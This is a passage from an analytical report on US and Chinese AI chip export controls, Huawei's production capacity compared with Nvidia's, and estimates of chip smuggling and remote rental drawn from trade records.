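In its last week the Biden administration also tried to limit how many AI chips each country could buy. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 allies. Most other countries would each have had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a general authorisation that large cloud companies could have applied for. Companies that received it could have placed no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group.

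The rule was a response to smuggling and to the fast growth of data centres in the Gulf and South-East Asia. It would also have required licences for the first time for the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting at 10²⁶ training operations. That threshold is now outdated, since Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations to train.

Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle criticized the rule, saying it would help Chinese competitors. Only ten of the 27 EU members were among the 18 allies, and the European Commission complained that the rule divided the EU's single market. Poland, which was outside the group, also protested. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply. In May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

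On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break US law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Countries that couldn't get Nvidia chips were therefore not supposed to buy the leading Chinese alternative either.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, and the H20's is 4,000 gigabytes a second, higher than the H100's. That suits the H20 to "reasoning" models, which produce long chains of text before they answer. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to export the H20. The limit was reportedly 1,400 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Such letters bind the companies that receive them, even when no rule has been published. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

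In July the administration promised to grant the licences after all. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that the controls had failed and were handing the Chinese market to Huawei. Officials partly adopted this argument, saying that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the payments would not reduce any security risk.

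### H200s under conditions

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, falls just within the limits. The H200 also qualifies. It has the same TPP as the H100, 6.7 times that of the H20, whose sale to China the government had stopped nine months before the revision.

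Exporters have to certify several things:

- American customers will not wait longer for any advanced chip because of the sale, and foundries will not divert capacity from chips for the United States.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer screens its customers and prevents unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter also lists remote users from eight places, among them China, Russia and Iran.
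- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States has tested samples from the shipment there.

The cap still allows large sales to China. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive 500,000, and that number would rise with every further American purchase. The cap applies to each product separately, so AMD's chips have their own allowance. Another condition becomes more restrictive over time. Only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026 qualify, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fit just under the limits.

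The change also applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. There the laboratory can test them and the government can collect a 25% import tariff. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would take a 25% share, and collecting it as an import tariff avoids the constitutional problem with taxing exports.

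BIS justified the rule by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI, whereas its argument in 2022 was about keeping advanced chips out of China. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year. Opponents in Congress objected that the sales would give China's laboratories the computing power they lacked. Sales also depended on Beijing, which discouraged Chinese companies from buying.

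### Chinese companies abroad

From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company was in a country such as Malaysia. The now-cancelled Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the strongest chips into the same paragraph as its new worldwide licence requirement. When the administration announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether the older one still applied.

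According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from 31 May, the licence requirement covers any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Russia. Data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

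A Chinese company could still avoid the requirement by renting the chips. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Singapore could therefore rent out chips to a customer in Shanghai even though nobody could have shipped them to that customer.

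### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence from anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Knowledge in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so exporters can't protect themselves by not asking. BIS did not declare remote access itself to be an export.

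Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The equivalent in H100s is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

or about 760 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need about seven and a half months to train the model with 100 billion parameters that ten thousand H100s could train in 17 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years. The limit thus prevents a Chinese laboratory from training a frontier model in one rented data centre, while leaving it enough for small experiments and for serving a modest number of users. The limit allows just as many H200s, although they run models faster.

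"Linked data centres", which share work over a network as if they were one, count together to stop a laboratory from avoiding the limit by renting 750 chips in each of several places. Separate sites that never exchange work seem to remain within the limit, but they are of little use for one large training run. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on both the threshold and how sites are added up before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

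The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, or they "face future export restrictions". The threat works because operators will want more chips, though it is weaker against any that are content with the ones they have.

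Commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, are exempt. But companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, run recommender systems and train language models, and can use the same chips for both. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its customer is computing.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company in Malaysia therefore has an advantage over a Malaysian one. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse status in the US control system.

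The rule makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements to convince a foundry that their product is not an AI chip. It also formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, so the US no longer has a licence requirement specific to model weights.

BIS called the remote-access control a logical extension of its existing rules and said it was needed because rented chips could train models for cyberattacks or for designing weapons. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan it was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. As an "interim final" rule, it took effect before anyone could comment, a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Morrison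 Foerster find some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rental deals "contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion have reason to worry about those assertions, because BIS can investigate past transactions.

### Controls on Russia

A chip exported to China needs a licence if it exceeds a performance threshold or goes to a restricted user, while almost any chip exported to Russia needs one. On 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS began to require licences for semiconductors, computers, telecommunications equipment and other technology on its control list, and announced that it would refuse most applications. It later added ordinary processors and memory chips of the kind found in household appliances, because Russia was using them in missiles and drones.

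Two foreign direct product rules extend these controls to goods made abroad. One covers controlled technology for Russia in general, and the other covers nearly everything for its military. The EU, Japan, Britain and other allies adopted similar bans, and in return BIS exempted exports from their territory. This coalition is much broader than the one against China. The Netherlands and Japan control exports of chipmaking equipment to China, but the United States has restricted AI chips mostly on its own.

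The EU also acted on remote access earlier than Washington. Its nineteenth sanctions package, from October 2025, bars European companies from selling Russian organisations access to AI models and high-performance computing. None of the American concessions of 2025 and 2026 extended to Russia. The January rule allows case-by-case review of applications for H200-class chips only for buyers in China and Macau, while applications for Russia still face a presumption of denial. Russian companies still obtain Western chips through intermediaries, but they have no legal source comparable to China's.

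### China's mineral licences

China produces nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its germanium, which manufacturers use in radar, fast electronics and optical equipment. It began requiring export licences for both in August 2023, a few months after the Netherlands and Japan announced their equipment controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after the American memory rule, it banned, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

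Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage, because carmakers, arms manufacturers and makers of chipmaking equipment need magnets that contain them, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of these metals. Some car factories outside China had to pause production within weeks.

Washington escalated next, at the end of September 2025, when BIS issued the affiliates rule. Until then, Chinese companies on the Entity List could often keep buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company owned 50% or more by listed entities, as BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains. Thousands of companies fell under restrictions overnight, and exporters had to work out for themselves who owned their customers.

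On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its export controls and copied the American method. Its new rule was a close equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, based on minerals instead of chip technology. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. China would decide case by case on licences for uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential.

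Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended the October controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) described the delay as one of Washington's key concessions. The exchange did not include the restrictions on AI chips themselves.

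The affiliates rule was due to return on 10 November 2026. The day before, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it by two months. China extended its own suspensions as the two governments negotiated a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The suspension of the gallium and germanium ban ends slightly later, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

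| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule (September 2025) | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| China's licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| China's wider controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and battery technology (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
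| China's export ban on 16 US entities (April 2025) | Suspended for two months from 10 November, though exporters still need licences |

The truce seems to have held back other American measures as well. Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that an interagency committee had approved the AI laboratory DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but that the administration held off to avoid escalating tensions. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed the report in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). If the report is right, China has gained more from its minerals than the suspension of one rule, since Huawei increasingly depends on CXMT for HBM. China's foreign ministry says that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold Chinese companies back. But the remote-access rule,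 which came a week after the two sides extended the truce, shows that Washington does not regard all new chip controls as off limits.

### Bills in Congress

Regulations are easy to reverse, and several bills would write parts of the policy into law. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The November rule covers only the chips used to provide that access, and a court might doubt BIS's authority to do even that, because BIS maintained for years that renting out computing power was not an export.

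The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to match American restrictions on chip factory equipment, including those on servicing machines already in China. If they did not, it would extend US jurisdiction over their companies. The act would end Washington's practice of letting the Dutch and Japanese governments regulate their own exporters, and ASML would lose part of its Chinese business.

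The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. A chip could, for example, answer a coded signal from a server whose position is known. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Nvidia opposes building controls into its hardware that a government or a hacker could misuse. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door. All three bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, a week before the first of the truce's suspensions runs out.

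## Estimates of the computing power the United States and China make and own

The export rules restrict particular chips and buyers, but researchers can't tell from them how short of computing power China is. Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, and smugglers do not report their sales, so researchers have to estimate both numbers. Their estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips.

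### How analysts count chips

American chips are easier to count because the companies that sell them publish accounts. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026. An analyst can convert that revenue into a number of chips by estimating prices and the mix of products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines company filings with analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases to estimate who owns the chips. Such counts exceed the number of chips in use because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be in use until months later.

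Engineers take a Huawei chip apart to see who made the logic dies and the memory, and analysts then estimate how many chips Huawei can make with the available supply of the scarcest part. Satellite pictures of a data centre's cooling equipment provide a separate check, because the equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw.

Most of the inputs to these estimates are partly guesswork, so researchers usually have a computer draw thousands of combinations of plausible values and calculate a result for each. They report the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. That range accounts only for the uncertainties they thought of, so the true figure could lie outside it if, for example, Huawei has a supplier nobody knows about.

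### Huawei's 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The Huawei figure depends on where the memory for its chips comes from.

Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of foreign HBM before the American memory controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used about 122 million gigabytes to make 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, with 128 each. That total includes memory lost in the fifth of packages that fail in assembly. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei also smuggled in memory during 2025, which left enough extra in the stockpile for another 150,000.

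In H100-equivalents, each Ascend 950 counts as 0.51 and each of the older 910Cs as about 0.77.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
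| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Huawei's total is close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's chips average 3.9 H100-equivalents each, for a total of 23 million. Huawei therefore produces 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia. It makes a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's are nearly seven times as powerful on average. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges, this percentage reaches only 6%.

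Half of the 1.5 million comes from a press report about Huawei's plans for the 950PR, so the count is less independent of the company than it looks. The supply of Chinese HBM is also in doubt. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without naming the manufacturer. If the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM are never made, Huawei's share falls to 3.3%. Errors of this size matter a lot to Huawei's customers but hardly change the comparison with Nvidia.

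### Density, defects and memory

SMIC's transistors are about half as dense as TSMC's. SMIC's next process should raise the density by about 20%, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. TSMC plans to advance two generations before then.

A designer can compensate for low density with larger dies, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of dies that work is

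Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those work, the same density of defects leaves only 12% of dies working at 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size that manufacturers can print.

Huawei's 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and by this formula 18% of such dies would work. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, of which 35% would work, so each wafer would yield about twice as much usable silicon. The 70% is an assumption, but the comparison illustrates why Huawei might accept a new chip that calculates more slowly than the old one.

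Huawei could probably get more logic dies than it can use. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, conservatively forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

Memory is scarcer. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI splits that gap into the amount of usable memory each company gets and what its chips do with each gigabyte:

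| Nvidia's advantage over a Huawei with only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total arithmetic | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The forecast for 2028 relies on CXMT raising its monthly HBM production from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000. If CXMT manages that, memory becomes much less of a problem and Huawei's weaker chips matter more. The controls on lithography machines would then hold Huawei back more than the controls on memory.

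### Huawei's plans for stronger systems

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips in one rack so that any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks. Its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due by the end of 2026 with 8,192 chips.

At that size Huawei can't keep every connection equally fast. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system, and data that crosses between pods may have to queue. This design works well if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Many recent language models contain many "experts", only a few of which process each token, and a large system can spread the experts over many chips. But Huawei hasn't published measurements of how fast distant chips can exchange data, and Epoch AI thinks there is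 too little evidence to assume that the larger systems make up for the weaker chips.

Huawei is also designing its chips for less precise arithmetic. A circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers needs much less silicon than one for 8-bit numbers, so a die of the same size can do more operations. The 950 does twice as many operations at 4 bits as at 8. Lower precision increases rounding errors, which developers can often tolerate when running a model but less easily when training one. Nvidia has made the same change, and its B300 performs 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations as the 950.

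In the longer term, Huawei wants to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It first used the technique in a 2026 phone chip, for which it reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Stacking suits China because export controls don't cover most die-bonding machines. It is much harder with AI chips, which are larger and give off far more heat. If 12% of large dies work, only one or two in a hundred randomly paired stacks will contain two working dies, though Huawei can avoid much of that loss by testing dies before bonding them. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028, which would raise its density advantage from about twofold to nearly fourfold.

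### Why Epoch AI expects a lag of three to four years

Huawei's Ascend 950 is still slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022, so Huawei is about four years behind today. In Huawei's 2025 roadmap, the first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024 was the Ascend 970, due four years later, in late 2028. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, even if it delivers every chip on time.

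*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reported that in September 2026 Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and announced yearly upgrades through 2029. The new plan aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold in the earlier plan. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, took the new plan into account and still put Huawei around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Much of the extra improvement probably comes from low-precision arithmetic, which H100-equivalents exclude because they count 8-bit operations.

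The new schedule weakens Epoch AI's estimate of a 17.5-fold gap in performance per chip by 2027. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's coming Rubin chip, at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, with the Ascend 950, at 2 quadrillion. If the 960DT arrives early and is only twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei first planned, Rubin will be about nine times as fast as the 960DT.

The lag is also shorter in memory bandwidth. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the chip a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, more than the B200's 8 terabytes, which would put Huawei a little over two years behind. But the chip needs 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT, so a given supply of memory will be enough for only a third as many chips. Huawei admitted at the launch that supply could not keep up, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend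 roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

### Earlier estimates

In December 2025 Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, made a similar comparison for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He offered two scenarios:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median scenario | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
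| Share of Nvidia's computing power, high scenario | 5% | 4% | 2% |

McGuire called the high scenario very aggressive because it was double the highest public estimates for 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, exactly as many as in the high scenario, and its 2026 figure is midway between the two scenarios. So McGuire's median for 2025 was too low by half, and the US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 was even further off. Both probably underestimated how long Huawei could keep making chips with stockpiled foreign parts.

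McGuire's conclusion still holds after the correction because Nvidia's output grew so much faster. Huawei's share shrinks in both of his scenarios. McGuire and Epoch AI agree on the gap per chip, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both started from the specifications that Nvidia and Huawei announced.

Epoch AI was less pessimistic about Chinese chips in an earlier article, which said that China's hardware was closing the gap on paper and that poor software and low production were the main obstacles. Its change of view probably has much to do with who made the chips. SemiAnalysis found that Taiwan's TSMC had produced the vast majority of the dies in the 910B and 910C, so the progress on paper owed a lot to TSMC. The 950, which relies much more on SMIC, is slower than its predecessor.

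### The case that the gap is smaller

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued on a podcast that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, since AI work divides easily among them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this, but he has a point about single large projects. The chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 together read 1,229 terabytes a second from memory, according to a reader who defended the company's approach on ChinaTalk. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips reads 576, or 8 per chip. The Huawei system is about twice as fast by this measure, but it needs more than five times as many chips and far more power.

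The argument fails for a whole country because connecting chips doesn't produce more of them. McGuire calculated that Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027 even in the high scenario, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable racks.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. For a company that mostly generates text, Huawei's chip could be a reasonable purchase even without export controls, provided the software works. However, there is no authoritative price for the 950DT yet, and some buyers can't get the chip.

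Huawei's share of total output is also higher when measured by memory bandwidth. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second, the 910C 3.2 and the 950DT 4. Multiplying these rates by the number of each chip gives about 3.9 million terabytes a second for all of Huawei's 2026 production. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM account for about a quarter of that, and Epoch AI puts their bandwidth at 1.4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's full share is therefore between 5% and 6%, compared with under 4% for arithmetic. Memory bandwidth is a better measure for running models than for training them.

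Software, by contrast, lowers the performance of Chinese chips in practice. According to McGuire, DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C reaches about 60% of an H100's performance in use, compared with 77% based on its specifications. Chinese developers have since reported better results. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, compared Huawei's systems with Nvidia's GB300 in a leaked conversation. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* says both claims need checking against technical papers and supply-chain data.

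China's planned factories are perhaps the best reason to expect a narrower gap. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its capacity for ordinary memory wafers by 2030 and to devote a growing share of it to HBM. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for all Chinese memory makers. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

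ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China. Epoch AI also found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in 2025. This is a commercial success, but it is weak evidence of how powerful Huawei's chips are, because the American and Chinese governments have kept most of Nvidia's chips out of China.

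### Who owns the existing chips

For a laboratory, the stock of chips it can use matters more than a single year's production. At the end of 2025 five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. China's share was just over 5% and had been falling.

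That figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and every Chinese brand except Huawei. ChinaTalk tried to count all of them:

| Source of China's computing power | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
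| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The two estimates are fairly consistent. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the Chinese-made total. Chinese-made chips and legal imports together come to 1.16 million, or just under 6% of a world total of about 20 million. The full total of 2.8 million is 14%, but more than half of it is smuggled and rented chips, for which the evidence is poorest. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone is 660,000.

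ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, based on how much computing power China would need to train and run its models. It came to nearly the same number, and the two writers compared results only after they had finished. This agreement is reassuring, but the second estimate includes some bold guesses, such as that Chinese companies use AI through paid interfaces about 40% as much as American ones.

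The Chinese government's figures are broadly similar. It reported 788 exaflops of computing power in June 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, measured here at 16-bit precision, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. The market researcher IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year. A reader of ChinaTalk cited a government speech that gave 1,590 instead, equal to about 1.6 million H100s if that number also refers to 16-bit operations. ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, excluding rented ones, is 1.8 million.

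Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that one American company has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry. Many competing laboratories also have to share China's computing power.

### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

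Totals don't show how many chips a developer can use for one training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track one of Huawei's data centres, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, by looking for finished buildings, spinning fans on the cooling towers, water vapour and parked cars. Epoch AI concluded that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers. It expects the site to have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

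In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in the United States, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, 5.6 times as much as Horinger. The difference in computing power is probably larger, because Nvidia's newer chips do more computing per megawatt. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since the first Colossus opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. At that pace the record would have reached about a million H100-equivalents in August 2026, some 12 times Horinger's total. A Google site in Nebraska had 80,000 in August 2024, so Horinger is about two years behind the American record.

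The two-year lag is shorter than the four-year lag of Huawei's chips, presumably because Huawei can put more of them in one place. The satellite estimate is also uncertain. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the building, so the analysts assumed a mixture of 910Bs and 910Cs, and a company could have a larger site that they haven't found.

### What became of the forecasts for 2026

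The forecasts for 2026 were least accurate about imports. When the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of H200 chips, McGuire considered a scenario in which China bought three million of them in 2026. Those chips would have provided more than three times the computing power that Huawei is likely to produce this year, and more than McGuire thought China could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

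The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government held back most of the imports. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because the $2.4 billion of sales the company reported for the quarter would come to only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the normal price. Nvidia may have sold most of the chips earlier or not yet recorded the sales, or the figure may be too high.

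If China let those 600,000 chips in, it would gain about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei makes in a year, so it is hard to blame China's shortage in 2026 on American controls alone. McGuire had expected Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 to be a negotiating tactic. Nearly a year later, Beijing is still refusing a much better chip, which looks more like a decision to protect Huawei and the other Chinese chip designers, even though it seriously harms China's AI laboratories.

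The forecasts for Huawei's own output have held up better so far. The estimate of 1.5 million chips matches what the company reportedly expected to ship, though nobody can check it until the year ends. The supply of Chinese HBM seems to be behind schedule. SemiAnalysis had expected CXMT to be using 30,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2026, but Downing still found no volume production in late November. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM this year, so in 2027 its output of chips with HBM will depend on CXMT, smugglers and whoever makes the memory that Huawei now sells under its own name.

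## What trade records and investigations show about smuggling and rental

Chinese laboratories use many American chips that appear in no record of legal sales to China. Smugglers took some of these chips into the country in breach of US export law. Chinese companies rent others remotely in data centres abroad, a practice that was mostly legal until November 2026. Smuggling leaves traces in customs statistics, court files and online marketplaces. The evidence on rental comes mainly from press reports of individual deals.

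### The gap in the customs statistics

If a factory in Taiwan ships a server to Malaysia and a trader there sends it on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it records exports by destination. China records an import from Taiwan because it records imports by country of manufacture. SemiAnalysis uses this difference to look for smuggled chips. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found that the server value China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China.

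The gap alone proves little, because any two countries' trade figures differ and ordinary servers also pass through third countries. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. In the Indonesian and Malaysian data, the average server cost $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary one. Eight Nvidia B300 chips, a common number for one server, would cost $320,000 at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each. The average price rose sharply in 2026 and now exceeds that of the servers Taiwan sends to the United States, which suggests that AI servers make up more of the trade.

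They put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If it consisted entirely of $400,000 servers with eight Nvidia B200s each, China would have received 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. At about 2.5 H100s per B200, that is equivalent to about 550,000 H100s in less than a year.

SemiAnalysis's estimate for all years is higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the power they draw. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so if most of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, the total could approach the equivalent of two million H100s.

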